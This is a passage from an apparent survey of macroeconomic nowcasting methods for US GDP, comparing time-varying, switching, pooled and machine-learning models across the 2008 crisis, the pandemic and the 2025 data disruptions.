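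A model that lets long-run growth drift can still be slow to detect a change, however. *Switching Macroeconomic Growth and Volatility* (Doz, Ferrara and Pionnier, 2025) uses a factor model of this kind for the US. With data up to 2019, the model dates the start of the decline in long-run growth to the early 2000s and puts growth in the early 2010s about one percentage point below its 2000 level. With only the data vintages available at the time, its estimate stayed above 3 percent until 2010, though it still fell sooner than the ten-year growth forecasts of the SPF panel.

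Simulated data show most clearly that letting a model drift can make it less accurate in calm times. Heinrich and Reif simulated economies and measured how well each model recovered the missing monthly values of a quarterly series. The model with drifting coefficients and volatility had errors 8 percent larger than the fixed VAR's when the true coefficients never changed, and 32 percent smaller when the coefficients drifted steadily. Its errors were 29 percent larger when the coefficients were constant but a few observations were extreme, because it treated a temporary burst of volatility as lasting. Each result rests on only ten simulated data sets, and a forecaster in late 2008 could not tell which case applied.

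### Volatility that drifts

Stochastic volatility lets the size of the shocks change over time, usually by making the logarithm of their variance a random walk. It mainly changes the width of a probability forecast. When Siliverstovs added it to the five- and 12-indicator models, the effect on RMSFE ranged from a 5 percent reduction to an 11 percent increase across forecast origins and business-cycle phases.

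The effect on probability forecasts was much larger. The next table shows how drifting volatility changed the average log score, where a plus sign means an improvement.

| Quarters | Model | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | After the quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 107 | Five indicators | +0.19 | +0.22 | +0.20 | +0.21 |
| All 107 | 12 indicators | +0.20 | +0.18 | +0.13 | +0.13 |
| 93 in expansion | Five indicators | +0.30 | +0.27 | +0.22 | +0.22 |
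| 93 in expansion | 12 indicators | +0.26 | +0.23 | +0.14 | +0.13 |
| 14 in recession | Five indicators | −0.48 | −0.12 | +0.03 | +0.15 |
| 14 in recession | 12 indicators | −0.20 | −0.11 | +0.09 | +0.14 |

The estimation sample starts in 1970, so the constant-volatility forecasts, like those of the Smets–Wouters model, were too wide for the calm years after the mid-1980s. Letting volatility drift narrowed the constant-volatility forecasts. For the five-indicator model in the first month of an expansion quarter, the density that the forecast assigned to the actual outcome rose by about 34 percent.

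In the first month of a recession quarter, letting volatility drift lowered the forecast density of actual growth by about 38 percent. The calm years had narrowed the forecast distribution, and growth then landed far out in its lower tail. Siliverstovs illustrates this with the fourth quarter of 2008, when the constant-volatility model's wider distribution gave the outcome a higher density. By the third month, drifting volatility no longer lowered the density on average, probably because monthly data had already moved the centre of the forecast towards the actual fall.

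Over all quarters, the gains outweigh the losses. For the five-indicator model in the first month, expansions add about 93 × 0.296 = 27.5 to the total log score and recessions subtract about 14 × 0.479 = 6.7. Constant volatility would be the better choice only if a recession quarter counted more than four times as much as an expansion quarter. A user who mainly wants to know the risk of a slump could reasonably weight recessions that heavily.

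Volatility estimates also rise late and fall slowly. Suppose each new variance estimate gives 95 percent of the weight to the old estimate and 5 percent to the latest squared error. If the standard deviation is 0.5 points and growth comes in 2.3 points below the forecast, the new standard deviation is

√(0.95 × 0.5² + 0.05 × 2.3²) = 0.71

This is still far too small for the quarter that follows if the slump continues. If the economy then returns to normal, the extra variance takes more than three years to halve, so the distributions are too wide for much of the recovery. In Siliverstovs's plots, the 12-indicator model with drifting volatility lost ground during the 2007–09 recession in forecasts made in the first two months of a quarter, and after the recession in forecasts made later in the quarter.

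Heinrich and Reif scored probability forecasts with the continuous ranked probability score, which is the weighted score described earlier with a weight of one at every growth rate. For GDP growth, no model was significantly better than their benchmark, which already has drifting volatility. Although the mixed-frequency VAR with drifting coefficients and constant volatility had the best GDP nowcasts, its probability forecasts for one, two and three quarters ahead were significantly worse than the benchmark's, by 6 to 12 percent over the whole sample.

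### Switching between recession and expansion

Drifting coefficients suit gradual change. A Markov-switching model instead gives each state of the economy its own parameters, and one such model produced the best recession forecasts in Chauvet and Potter's comparison. Doz and colleagues built a dynamic factor model that switches between recession and expansion and, separately, between high and low volatility. Its data are quarterly GDP and four monthly series that the NBER uses to date recessions: industrial production, manufacturing and trade sales, personal income excluding transfers, and employment.

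The factor's equation has a different intercept for each combination of states:

| | Low volatility | High volatility |
|---|---|---|
| Expansion | 0.03 | 0.23 |
| Recession | −0.25 | −0.77 |

This lets the model treat the mild recession of 2001 and the deep one of 2007–09 as different events, but it leaves few observations for estimating each number. The data from 1970 to 2019 contain only seven recessions, and the 95 percent interval for the high-volatility recession runs from −1.07 to −0.42.

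The probability of recession changes each month by Bayes' rule:

new probability = P × R / [P × R + (1 − P) × E]

P is the probability before the month's data arrive. R and E are the densities of those data in the recession and expansion states. Doz and colleagues count 83 recession months in their sample, and their figures imply a monthly chance of about 1.2 percent of entering a recession and about 8.4 percent of leaving one.

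Suppose the economy is certainly in expansion and then has four weak months in a row, each five times as likely in a recession as in an expansion. The probability of recession rises to 6 percent after the first month, 25 percent after the second, 61 percent after the third and 86 percent after the fourth. A single month 100 times as likely in a recession as in an expansion would raise it to 54 percent. A switching model's forecast can therefore fall more than proportionally when the data are extremely bad, unlike a linear model's.

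To avoid false alarms, Doz and colleagues announce a recession only when the probability has been above 0.7 for three months in a row. In the example, this adds two months to the four. With the data available at the time, their rule would have announced the recession in October 2008, two months before the NBER did but about ten months after the recession started, and after Lehman failed. The rule did better at the end of the recession, when it would have announced the recovery in October 2009, eleven months before the NBER.

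They also tested forecasts made six months before each GDP release, for quarters from the second of 2007 to the end of 2019. Each model forecast the rate that GDP growth should fall below only 5 or 10 percent of the time, and the test penalised it for setting this rate too high or too low. The full model's penalty was 14 to 16 percent lower than that of a linear factor model and 13 to 17 percent lower than that of a switching model with constant volatility. The linear model understated the risk of a deep fall, and the switching model overstated it by about as much. The comparison covers 51 quarters, of which only two or three would be expected to fall in the lowest 5 percent, so the result depends largely on a single recession.

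The model's forecast distributions stretch further down than up in bad times, even though it uses no financial data. In a simpler version with constant volatility, Doz and colleagues let an index of financial conditions affect the chance of entering a recession, and found that tighter conditions raised that chance. The index could in principle give a warning before output falls, but they left open whether including it improves real-time forecasts.

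### Changing models when growth is weak

A forecaster can also switch between whole models with a rule simple enough to work out by hand. Kim, Kim and Swanson (2021), in *Mixing Mixed Frequency and Diffusion Indices in Good Times and in Bad*, call the result a hybrid:

if latest GDP growth > threshold: use the autoregression

otherwise: use a model with indices built from many indicators

The threshold is average growth so far, either since the start of the sample or over a rolling window. The rolling average stayed between about 0.7 and 0.9 percent a quarter. The indices include factors from 143 monthly series and the Philadelphia Fed's daily index of business conditions. The rule does not need NBER dates, but any quarter of below-average growth triggers the larger model, even outside a recession.

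For growth one quarter ahead from 1987 to 2012, the best hybrid's mean squared error was 9.4 percent lower than that of the best model without switching. From the end of 2007 to mid-2009, it was 34.3 percent lower. The hybrid reduced RMSFE by about 5 percent over the full period and 19 percent over the shorter one. If those seven quarters accounted for 27 percent of the non-switching model's squared error, they would explain the entire gain over the 26 years. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the rolling threshold's lead depends heavily on the recession. At most other times, the average since the start of the sample worked better.

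Both models in the comparison are the best of a large set, which included 37 groups of indicators. The researchers could identify them only after seeing the errors. The advantage of switching is more believable than the size of the gain, because hybrids also came first at the longer horizons. A simple average of models never ranked among the five best for GDP.

The timing of the switch also depends on revised data, which Kim and colleagues used throughout. In August 2008, BEA's second estimate of second-quarter growth was 3.3 percent annualised, or about 0.8 percent on the quarter. That is within the range of the rolling threshold, so a forecaster applying the rule then might well have stayed with the autoregression. The later revision to 0.6 percent annualised, which forecasters did not have in 2008, put growth clearly below the threshold.

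### Moving weight between models

A switch has to be all or nothing, whereas a combined forecast can move gradually. Del Negro, Hasegawa and Schorfheide (2016), in *Dynamic prediction pools*, combined the DSGE model with financial frictions and the version without them. If λ(t) is the weight on the model with frictions, the combined density is

p(y) = λ(t) × p_F(y) + (1 − λ(t)) × p_N(y)

where p_F and p_N are the densities from the models with and without frictions. The weight changes over time through a hidden variable:

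x(t) = ρ x(t−1) + √(1 − ρ²) ε(t)

λ(t) = Φ(x(t))

Here ε(t) is a standard normal shock, ρ sets how persistent the weight is, and Φ is the normal distribution function, which keeps the weight between 0 and 1. Once an outcome y is known, the probability of each possible weight changes in proportion to the density that the combination with that weight gave to y:

new probability of λ ∝ old probability of λ × [λ p_F(y) + (1 − λ) p_N(y)]

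If every weight between 0 and 1 is equally likely at first, the average weight on the model with frictions starts at 0.5, ignoring the drift in x. A quarter whose outcome is 20 times as likely under that model as under the one without frictions raises the average to 0.65, and a second such quarter raises it to 0.74. Even if the outcome were impossible under the model without frictions, the first quarter could not raise the average above two-thirds.

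Bayesian model averaging, a more common method, assumes that one of the models is true and each quarter multiplies their odds by the ratio of the densities they gave the outcome. From equal weights, one outcome 20 times as likely under the model with frictions would raise that model's weight to 0.95. But the model without frictions forecast better in calm years. If its log score had been higher by 0.1 in each of 40 quarters before the crisis, the weight on the model with frictions would have fallen to about 0.02. One such outcome in the crisis would then raise it only to 0.27, and a second to 0.88. Dynamic pools avoid this problem because they don't assume that either model is true.

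*Combining Models for Forecasting and Policy Analysis*, a 2015 post by the same researchers on the New York Fed's research blog, Liberty Street Economics, explains the method. It compares forecasts of average growth and inflation over four quarters, made from 1991 to 2011. The model with frictions was more accurate after the dot-com boom ended and in 2007–09. The combination, whose weights used only data available at each date, was nearly as accurate as the better model most of the time, including in the recession.

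The pool's weight on the model with financial frictions rose before Lehman failed, in response to the financial stress that began in 2007. That was quick, because a forecast made in July 2007 for the following four quarters could not be scored until the end of July 2008, when BEA published second-quarter growth. If a shock came without earlier financial stress, the weights would not change until the first bad GDP figures came out.

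Two periods of financial stress in 20 years are little evidence of how quickly the weights would move next time. The pool must also contain a suitable model for the weights to move towards, and researchers added this one after they had seen the crisis.

Other pools show the same shift. In *Real-Time Forecasting Using Mixed-Frequency VARs with Time-Varying Parameters*, an earlier version of the VAR study, Heinrich and Reif (2020) chose model weights to maximise past accuracy. The model with drifting coefficients and volatility received a large weight from the start of the 2008 recession. The weighted forecasts beat simple averages of the models in almost every case, but the SPF's nowcasts of GDP growth were still better than those of the mixed-frequency VARs.

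McAlinn (2018), in *Dynamic Mixed Frequency Synthesis for Economic Nowcasting*, moved weight between indicators. He first made a separate probability forecast of US GDP growth from industrial production, from employment, from capacity utilisation and from past growth. He then combined them with a regression whose coefficients follow random walks:

growth(t) = θ₀(t) + θ₁(t) × forecast 1 + … + θ₄(t) × forecast 4 + error

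θ(t) = θ(t−1) + ω(t)

The weights need not add up to one. The intercept θ₀ can correct a bias that all four forecasts share, which a pool with weights between 0 and 1 cannot do. McAlinn fitted separate weights for forecasts made with and without the first two months of the quarter's data, because an indicator's usefulness may depend on how much of the quarter it covers.

From 1991 to 2015, his combination had a mean squared error at least 10 percent lower than every MIDAS regression, mixed-frequency VAR and autoregression he tried. Adding two months of data from within the quarter cut the combination's mean squared error by about 15 percent, or 8 percent in RMSFE. In the 2008 crisis, the autoregression and the MIDAS regressions adapted poorly, and the combination's errors rose much less than theirs.

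Monthly data explain more of the crisis result than changing weights do. Given two months of data, the mixed-frequency VARs were hurt least of all the rivals in 2008, although McAlinn combined them with equal weights and kept their coefficients fixed. They had lost most of their ground in the calmer first half of the test. The combination's own weights also changed more gradually in the crisis when it had two months of data than when it had none from the quarter. Without that data, it shifted towards industrial production, which may have responded to the shock faster than employment.

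The forecaster has to choose how fast the weights can change. McAlinn chose a speed at which information loses about 5 percent of its value each quarter, which gives the regression an effective memory of about 20 quarters. He based this choice on performance in the testing period, which probably makes his results look somewhat better than a forecaster could have achieved at the time.

### Learned models and the trouble with testing them

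Drifting, switching and reweighting models mostly use linear equations. Machine-learning models also estimate the form of the relationship. Heinrich and Reif suggest one such model, the non-parametric VAR of Florian Huber and colleagues, as an alternative to drifting volatility when shocks are extreme.

A regression tree sorts past quarters into groups by the values of their indicators and forecasts the average growth of the matching group. It can therefore give a drop in production more weight when credit is also tight. But neither a single tree nor an average of many can forecast growth lower than the lowest in its sample. If the lowest was −0.9 percent, the forecast cannot reach −2 percent, however bad the indicators are.

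A Gaussian process forecasts growth from past quarters according to how similar their indicators were. In a common version, the similarity between two quarters is exp(−d²/2), where d is the distance between their indicators in units that the model estimates. Suppose average growth is 0.7 percent, and the only past quarter that resembles the current one had growth of −1.0 percent. If there is no measurement noise, the forecast is

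0.7 + exp(−d²/2) × (−1.0 − 0.7)

The forecast is −0.33 percent at a distance of 1, 0.47 at a distance of 2 and 0.68 at a distance of 3. It moves toward average growth as the current quarter becomes less like anything in the sample, which is the wrong direction if the indicators are worse than ever before. The standard deviation does rise, and is back at its maximum at a distance of 3. Adding a linear part to the model reduces the problem by letting the forecast keep falling as the indicators worsen.

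Neural networks can fit more complicated relationships but need more data. A quarterly US sample from 1970 to the end of 2007 has 152 quarters and six recessions, which is very little to learn from. Time-series foundation models, such as Amazon's Chronos and Google's TimesFM, are meant to overcome this by training on large collections of other series. Language models train on text and can use information in news reports that no statistical series covers.

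This outside knowledge makes a test on 2008 unfair when the training data run past that year, because later text describes the collapse, the GDP figures and the policy response. A language model asked in 2026 to forecast the fourth quarter of 2008 from October's data may be reproducing what it was trained on. Telling it to ignore later events does not remove them from its parameters. Hiding the date may not help, because the sharp fall in share prices and the jump in credit spreads would identify the quarter.

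A small leak can produce a large apparent gain. Suppose a forecast gives a weight of 30 percent to the remembered outcome and 70 percent to a forecast made without that memory. Every error, and therefore the RMSFE, then shrinks by 30 percent. In Schorfheide and Song's test, a mixed-frequency VAR reduced the RMSFE by less than that, 27 percent relative to a quarterly VAR at the end of the quarter. The leak probably distorts forecast rankings most for the crisis, because far more has been written about late 2008 than about an ordinary quarter.

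Foundation models for time series have the same problem even if their training data contain no US GDP figures. Industrial production in other countries, company sales and web searches for unemployment benefits all moved sharply during the US slump, so a model trained on these series through 2009 has indirect information about it.

Researchers can estimate the leak by comparing a model's accuracy relative to a benchmark before and after the end of its training data. A large drop suggests that the earlier forecasts drew on outcomes in the training data, although growth may also have become harder to predict. A cleaner method is to train a separate model for each forecast origin, using only material published by then, but this takes a lot of computing and the earlier models have much less text to learn from. Testing only on quarters after the training data ends avoids the leak entirely, but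 a model trained on text up to the end of 2025 has only a handful of such quarters by December 2026, none of which resembles late 2008.

Choosing a DSGE model with financial frictions after the crisis is a milder form of the same hindsight. Its effect is limited because the choice of equations reflects only the knowledge that credit mattered, while training on later text can also reveal how far output fell in a particular quarter.

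### Finding out that the ranking has changed

A forecaster who keeps several models still needs to know when to change from one to another. The fluctuation test of Raffaella Giacomini and Barbara Rossi looks for changes in the ranking by measuring relative accuracy over a moving window. In simplified form, its statistic is

F(t) = [sum of d over the m quarters in the window] / (s × √m)

where d is one model's squared error minus the other's in a given quarter, and s is the standard deviation of d over the whole sample. A plot of F shows when each model was ahead. If F goes beyond a critical value at any date, the test rejects the hypothesis that the two models were equally accurate throughout. The critical value is higher than in a Diebold–Mariano test because the test looks at many windows and uses the most extreme one.

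Suppose two models are equally accurate in ordinary quarters, but one is far better, by the same amount, in each crisis quarter. With a sample of 100 quarters and a window of 30, the critical value at the 5 percent level is about 3. Ignoring correlation between quarters, the test statistic is 1.8 after one crisis quarter, 2.6 after two and 3.2 after three. A larger gap does not change these values, because the standard deviation in the denominator rises in proportion.

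If the fourth quarter of 2008 counts as the first crisis quarter, the third was the second quarter of 2009. BEA published its first estimate for that quarter at the end of July 2009, a month after the recession ended. A ten-quarter window would have detected the change after two quarters, but a single freak quarter would have come close to triggering the test. The test is designed for a completed sample, so a forecaster who repeated it every quarter would need a stricter critical value to avoid false alarms.

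The running total of squared errors has the same delay, because it jumps only after the statistical agency publishes GDP for that quarter. So does every method that learns from past GDP errors, including dynamic pools and McAlinn's changing weights. A Markov-switching model can react sooner because monthly data change its regime probabilities, although the rule that Doz and colleagues used still took most of 2008 to react.

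Fossati's estimates imply that large gaps in accuracy last about two quarters on average. A forecaster who waited for proof in the example above would probably have adopted the crisis model just as its advantage ended. Factor models have often done worse than an autoregression in expansions, so changing late could make forecasts of the recovery worse.

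## Did updating within the quarter help in other crises?

Models that used monthly data beat simple autoregressions by a wide margin in the recessions of the 1970s and early 1980s and again in the pandemic, though in 2020 only once the statistics covered the collapse. Early in 2025, a single trade report lowered one prominent nowcast of US output growth by almost four percentage points, to more than a point below BEA's first estimate.

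### Twelve methods in three periods

Hopp (2022), in *Benchmarking Econometric and Machine Learning Methodologies in Nowcasting*, compared twelve methods of nowcasting US GDP growth in a pseudo-real-time test. The test covers 1972–1983 (which includes three recessions), 2005–2010, and 2016 to the third quarter of 2021. Hopp nowcast each quarter five times, once a month from the quarter's first month to the second month after its end.

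The benchmark is an ARMA model, an autoregression that also uses its own past errors. Several of the methods compared with it come from machine learning. A long short-term memory network (LSTM) is a neural network that reads data in time order and keeps a memory from one period to the next, while a feedforward network has no such memory. Ridge regression is ordinary regression with a penalty on large coefficients. Random forests and gradient boosting combine many regression trees. The table gives each method's RMSFE relative to the benchmark's, averaged over the five nowcasts.

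| Method | 1972–1983 | 2005–2010 | 2016–2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian mixed-frequency VAR | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.37 |
| LSTM | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.30 |
| Dynamic factor model | 0.71 | 0.86 | 0.51 |
| MIDAS | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.53 |
| Ridge regression | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.55 |
| Mixed-frequency VAR without priors | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.56 |
| Ordinary regression | 0.84 | 0.98 | 0.48 |
| Feedforward network | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.48 |
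| Random forest | 0.85 | 0.99 | 0.79 |
| Gradient boosting | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| Single regression tree | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| ARMA benchmark | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The Bayesian VAR came first in the first of the three periods and second to the LSTM in the other two, although they were practically tied for 2005–2010. Hopp names the LSTM the best method overall, based on a combined score in which small month-to-month revisions count for a quarter. The Bayesian VAR made the largest revisions of any method in the last two periods. Without the revision part, the same score puts it first, at about 0.06 against 0.15 on a scale where 0 is best. In a crisis a nowcast has to move a long way quickly, so penalising large revisions seems the wrong test. Hopp also wrote the LSTM software used in the comparison and may have known how to tune it better than some of the other methods.

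Nine of the twelve methods kept the parameters estimated on the training sample. The LSTM that did so well in 2020 was trained on data up to 2015, so its accuracy came from new data, not re-estimation. The other three methods, the ARMA model and the two VARs, also used later data in estimation, which Hopp considers a small advantage.

The pandemic column is a poor guide to ordinary quarters because one quarter can account for most of the total squared error. Output fell by 9.4 percent in the second quarter of 2020. A forecast of 0.5 percent growth would have missed by 9.9 points and added 98 to the total, while 22 other quarters with errors of half a point would have added 5.5 between them. The ARMA model was the most accurate of the twelve in the part of that period before 2020.

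The tree methods, which cannot forecast a fall larger than any in their training data, predicted only small contractions for the second quarter of 2020. The dynamic factor model, which had the best euro-area nowcasts after 2008, ranked sixth in this comparison for 2005–2010. Hopp found that it did better in the two later periods when it used the shorter list of indicators from the first period. The ranking of the better methods evidently depends on the choice of data as well as on the crisis.

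### The Bayesian VAR against the surveys

Hopp's test does not include professional forecasters. McCracken, Owyang and Sekhposyan (2021), in *Real-Time Forecasting and Scenario Analysis Using a Large Mixed-Frequency Bayesian VAR*, include them and use the data vintages that forecasters had. Their VAR follows Ghysels's design, which treats an indicator's three monthly values in a quarter as separate variables, so twelve monthly indicators and GDP make 37 variables. A smaller version with five indicators has 16. They update the forecast after each data release, up to 49 times for one quarter.

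The next table gives the RMSFE, in annualised percentage points, of nowcasts made just after each month's employment report. The nowcasts cover the second quarter of 1992 to the first quarter of 2017.

| Nowcast made in | SPF | Blue Chip | AR(2) | Small VAR | Large VAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First month of the quarter | 1.77 | 1.60 | 1.99 | 1.80 | 2.08 |
| Second month | 1.44 | 1.46 | 1.84 | 1.78 | 1.81 |
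| Third month | 1.44 | 1.27 | 1.82 | 1.47 | 1.57 |
| Month after the quarter | 1.44 | 0.97 | 1.82 | 1.32 | 1.53 |

Monthly data cut the small VAR's error by 27 percent between the first row and the last. Just before the GDP release, its error was still 36 percent larger than that of the Blue Chip forecasters. Its error was smaller than the SPF's in the last row only because the survey was by then two months old.

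Adding seven more indicators made the point forecasts worse at every stage, though the larger model's probability forecasts were usually better. Four quarters ahead, the small VAR was as accurate as the AR(2), and the large one was 12 percent worse. The sample covers 25 years with two recessions and ends before the pandemic. McCracken and colleagues do not report recessions separately, so their results cannot show how the model performs in a crisis.

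### An old model in a new crisis

Schorfheide and Song (2021), in *Real-Time Forecasting with a (Standard) Mixed-Frequency VAR During a Pandemic*, used the same eleven-variable model that had tracked the 2008 slump better than a quarterly VAR, without changing its design. They published its forecasts every month from 30 April 2020 to 31 August 2021. The estimation sample always ended in January 2020, so only the model's estimate of the current state of the economy changed between forecasts. This makes the exercise an unusually clean test of state updating. It also involved no hindsight, because the forecasts were public before the outcomes.

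The first forecasts were poor. On 30 April the model forecast that GDP would fall 2.8 percent on the quarter in the second quarter and that unemployment would be 5.2 percent. GDP fell 9.4 percent and unemployment was 13.1 percent. The latest figures on jobs and production were for March, when the downturn had just begun. The model had April's interest rates and share prices, but average share prices were higher in April than in March. The SPF panel answered a week or two later and could use judgement, and its median GDP forecast was much closer.

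In May, once the model had April's data, its forecasts became too pessimistic. Figures that bad could fit the model only if the shocks were enormous, and in its equations shocks to the level of output fade very slowly. It forecast that GDP would stay 15 to 20 percent below its December 2019 level until the end of 2021, with unemployment above 13 percent. GDP actually returned to its late-2019 level within that time, and unemployment fell below 6 percent. The June forecast was slightly less pessimistic. Forecasters in the SPF had predicted a much faster recovery.

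From July 2020 the model's forecasts were about as good as the SPF's. Its GDP forecasts from the third and fourth quarters were accurate over the following year, and more accurate than the SPF's. Both missed the rise in inflation in 2021. Schorfheide and Song judge the forecasts from plots and do not calculate average errors, because they have only 17 forecast dates and six surveys.

Shocks fade slowly in the model, which made its May forecast badly wrong but probably helped later. By July the data covered the partial rebound of May and June, so the model started from roughly the right level. The rest of the recovery was gradual, as the model's equations implied.

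### Why leaving out a few months helped

Extreme months distort the parameters when a forecaster re-estimates the model, but they are indispensable for state updating.

To see the harm, suppose 200 ordinary months, in which growth varies around its average with a standard deviation of 1, give a persistence estimate of 0.30. This least-squares estimate is the sum of the products of neighbouring months, 60, divided by the sum of squares, 200. Growth is then 2 points below average in March, 20 below in April and 6 above in May.

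| Sample ends in | Sum of products | Sum of squares | Persistence | Forecast for the next month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | 60 | 200 | 0.30 | – |
| April | 60 + 40 = 100 | 200 + 4 = 204 | 0.49 | −9.8 |
| May | 100 − 120 = −20 | 204 + 400 = 604 | −0.03 | −0.2 |

Including April alone raises the estimate by more than half, because a bad month followed a weak one. This changes the forecast for May from −6.0 to −9.8. A month later the estimate is about zero. Neither estimate has much to do with how the economy works in ordinary times.

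Schorfheide and Song saw the same thing in their model. When they estimated it on all the data, the May 2020 median forecast put GDP more than 40 percent below its December 2019 level by the end of 2020, compared with about 20 percent with the January parameters. The difference was smaller in June. By January 2021, the choice of parameters hardly affected the median forecasts and mainly changed the width of the intervals around them.

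The filter that estimates the current state still used every month. If it had skipped March to June as well, July's forecasts would have started from February's economy, with output roughly 10 percent too high. Schorfheide and Song recommend leaving out only those four months when estimating a VAR.

Whether this advice applies to other crises depends on what forecasters can learn from the extreme months. Data from a lockdown reveal little about how the economy behaves outside one, but data from the autumn of 2008 may reveal a good deal about how output responds when credit becomes scarce. A forecaster who dropped those months would have deleted most of the evidence for the financial factor that Cheng and colleagues found.

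### Modelling a burst of volatility

Instead of deleting months, a forecaster can keep them and give them less weight. In Lenza and Primiceri (2020), in *How to estimate a VAR after March 2020*, the ordinary VAR gains one factor:

variables(t) = constant + B × past values + s(t) × shocks(t)

The factor s(t) is 1 until February 2020 and has a separate value for each of the next three months. Dividing the equation by s(t) turns it back into an ordinary VAR, with each month weighted by 1/s(t)². On monthly US data, the estimates of s(t) were about 17 for March, 70 for April and 20 for May. April therefore gets about 1/4,900 of the weight of a normal month, which is almost the same as leaving it out.

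Dropping the three months gave Lenza and Primiceri nearly the same parameters as their own method, whereas treating them as ordinary data gave explosive results. They object to dropping the data because forecast ranges are then estimated as if next month's shocks will be of normal size, which makes the ranges too narrow. The working paper says that dropping "vastly underestimates uncertainty", but the published version, *How to estimate a vector autoregression after March 2020* (Lenza and Primiceri, 2022), says only that it "may" do so.

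The evidence from the pandemic forecasts is mixed. Schorfheide and Song left the spring data out of estimation for their July 2020 forecast. Unemployment then fell faster than their model predicted and ended up outside its 90 percent band, as would happen if the band were too narrow. But when they tried the volatility factor in their model in 2021, the point forecasts were similar and the ranges were unreasonably wide.

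The trouble is how fast the extra volatility fades. After May 2020 the factor follows

s = 1 + (s for May − 1) × ρᵏ

where k is the number of months since May. Lenza and Primiceri had no later data, so they started from a guess of 0.8 for ρ. With a May value of 20, shocks would still be 4.2 times their normal size in January 2021 and 1.8 times in July. Schorfheide and Song's estimate, made with later data, also faded too slowly. Stochastic volatility has the same weakness in a stronger form. Schorfheide and Song point to work by Carriero and colleagues that adds one-off outliers to it, so that a single wild month does not raise the estimated volatility for years.

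### What weekly data could add

The April 2020 forecast failed because it lacked recent data, though some more timely data were available. New claims for unemployment benefits jumped from about 280,000 in the week to 14 March to 3.3 million the next week, a figure the Labor Department published on 26 March. The monthly jobs report did not show the collapse until 8 May, six weeks later. On 30 April, the mixed-frequency VAR still forecast average unemployment of 5.2 percent for the quarter, although claims in the weekly reports already totaled about 30 million.

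Lewis, Mertens and Stock responded with a weekly economic index that tracks the common movement in several fast indicators. They estimated it on data from 2008 onward and, according to Schorfheide and Song, did not treat the second quarter of 2020 as an outlier.

Weekly data are better at showing that something has happened than at measuring how much GDP will fall. The previous record for weekly claims was under 700,000, in 1982, so a regression of GDP growth on claims would have had to extrapolate to nearly ten times that level. The weekly figures would have stopped a forecaster from trusting −2.8 percent, but getting from there to −9.4 percent took judgement or a coefficient that happened to be right.

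### When a release misleads

The shock in early 2025 was mainly in the data. The Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta publishes GDPNow, a running estimate of GDP that forecasts each component separately and adds them up. In a single update on 28 February, its nowcast for the first quarter fell from 2.3 to −1.5 percent at an annual rate. The Atlanta Fed's *GDPNow and the Gold Factor* (2025) traces the fall to a surge in imports, much of it gold. Gold imports, usually $1 billion to $4 billion a month, reached almost $34 billion in January.

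GDP subtracts imports because they are already counted in consumption, investment or inventories but were produced abroad. Gold bars bought as a store of value are not counted in those categories, so BEA largely leaves them out of GDP's import figure, whereas the model included them. The early trade report also does not show gold separately. The bars were recorded under finished metal shapes, within "industrial supplies and materials", and the line labelled nonmonetary gold barely moved. The Atlanta Fed calculates in *The Switch Changing Conditions behind New GDPNow Model* (2025) that removing the gold in full would have raised the nowcast by 3.6 points. The actual correction was a little over half that, partly because the model does not rely entirely on the monthly trade figures.

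The bank published a gold-adjusted version beside the standard one from 6 March and replaced the standard model with it on 30 April. For the new version, the bank leaves out the early report's figures on industrial supplies and uses the full trade report once it is available.

The gold adjustment did not make the Atlanta Fed's nowcast reliably accurate. Economist Writing Every Day's blog post *GDPNow* (2025) reports that in mid-April the gold-adjusted nowcast was −0.1 percent, while the New York Fed's model showed about 2.6 percent. The New York Fed uses a dynamic factor model, which treats imports as one sign of activity among many and does not subtract them. That may be why the import surge distorted its nowcast less. BEA's first estimate was −0.3 percent. The Atlanta Fed's *Challenges in Forecasting GDP Growth Last Quarter and This Quarter* (2025) gives the final nowcasts, from 29 April,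 as −2.7 percent for the standard model and −1.5 percent for the gold-adjusted one. The adjusted nowcast was therefore 0.2 points too high two weeks before the release and 1.2 points too low the day before it.

Inventories explain most of that last miss. Firms were also importing ordinary goods rapidly, and these should have shown up as stocks. The monthly inventory figures did not capture them all, so BEA added an adjustment for March. Inventories contributed 2.25 points to growth in BEA's estimate and 0.30 in both nowcasts. The Atlanta Fed puts the effect of the March adjustment alone at roughly 0.8 to 1.0 points. Reweighting past errors could not have predicted this adjustment, because it was a judgement made within BEA.

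GDPNow's final nowcasts missed BEA's first estimate by an average of 0.51 points from 2014 to 2019 and 0.65 points from 2021 to early 2025. The 0.65 average uses the gold-adjusted nowcast for the last of the period's 17 quarters. Using the standard model's nowcast, which was still the official one, would raise the average to about 0.72.

### When releases stop

The federal shutdown that began on 1 October 2025 delayed the first third-quarter GDP figure until late December. Forecasters were still making backcasts of third-quarter growth in December, when they would normally have had two official figures. The Bureau of Labor Statistics did not carry out its household survey for October, so the United States has no unemployment rate for that month.

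A Kalman filter can skip the missing figures, but its uncertainty grows. In the earlier example, with persistence of 0.9 and a gain of 0.60, the standard deviation of the estimate of current activity is normally 0.77 times the usual monthly shock. It rises to 1.22 after one month without data and 1.48 after two. If a figure arrives the next month, the gain is 0.74 instead of 0.60, so the first release after the gap moves the nowcast more than the same surprise would in a normal month.

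Other methods have more trouble. A MIDAS regression with a separate coefficient for October's unemployment rate cannot produce a forecast until someone fills in the missing number. Combinations that weight models by recent accuracy had no new GDP figure to measure that accuracy against until late December. The shutdown was also part of the shock, since federal employees' work counts as output, and private surveys or factory data would not show its absence.

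### A slow crisis and a sudden stop

Hopp's results for each month of the quarter show that the 2008 and 2020 crises appeared in the data differently. The table gives the RMSFE relative to the ARMA benchmark for the two best methods.

| Nowcast made in | Bayesian VAR, 2005–2010 | LSTM, 2005–2010 | Bayesian VAR, 2016–2021 | LSTM, 2016–2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First month of the quarter | 0.57 | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.74 |
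| Second month | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.19 |
| Third month | 0.78 | 0.63 | 0.15 | 0.22 |
| Month after the quarter | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.14 | 0.20 |

Around 2008, the LSTM's forecasts improved a little with each month of the quarter, while the Bayesian VAR did no better relative to the benchmark in the middle of the quarter than at its start. In the pandemic period, both models were only moderately better than the benchmark in the first month. The LSTM's error relative to the benchmark then fell by three-quarters in the second month, and the Bayesian VAR's fell by the same proportion in the third.

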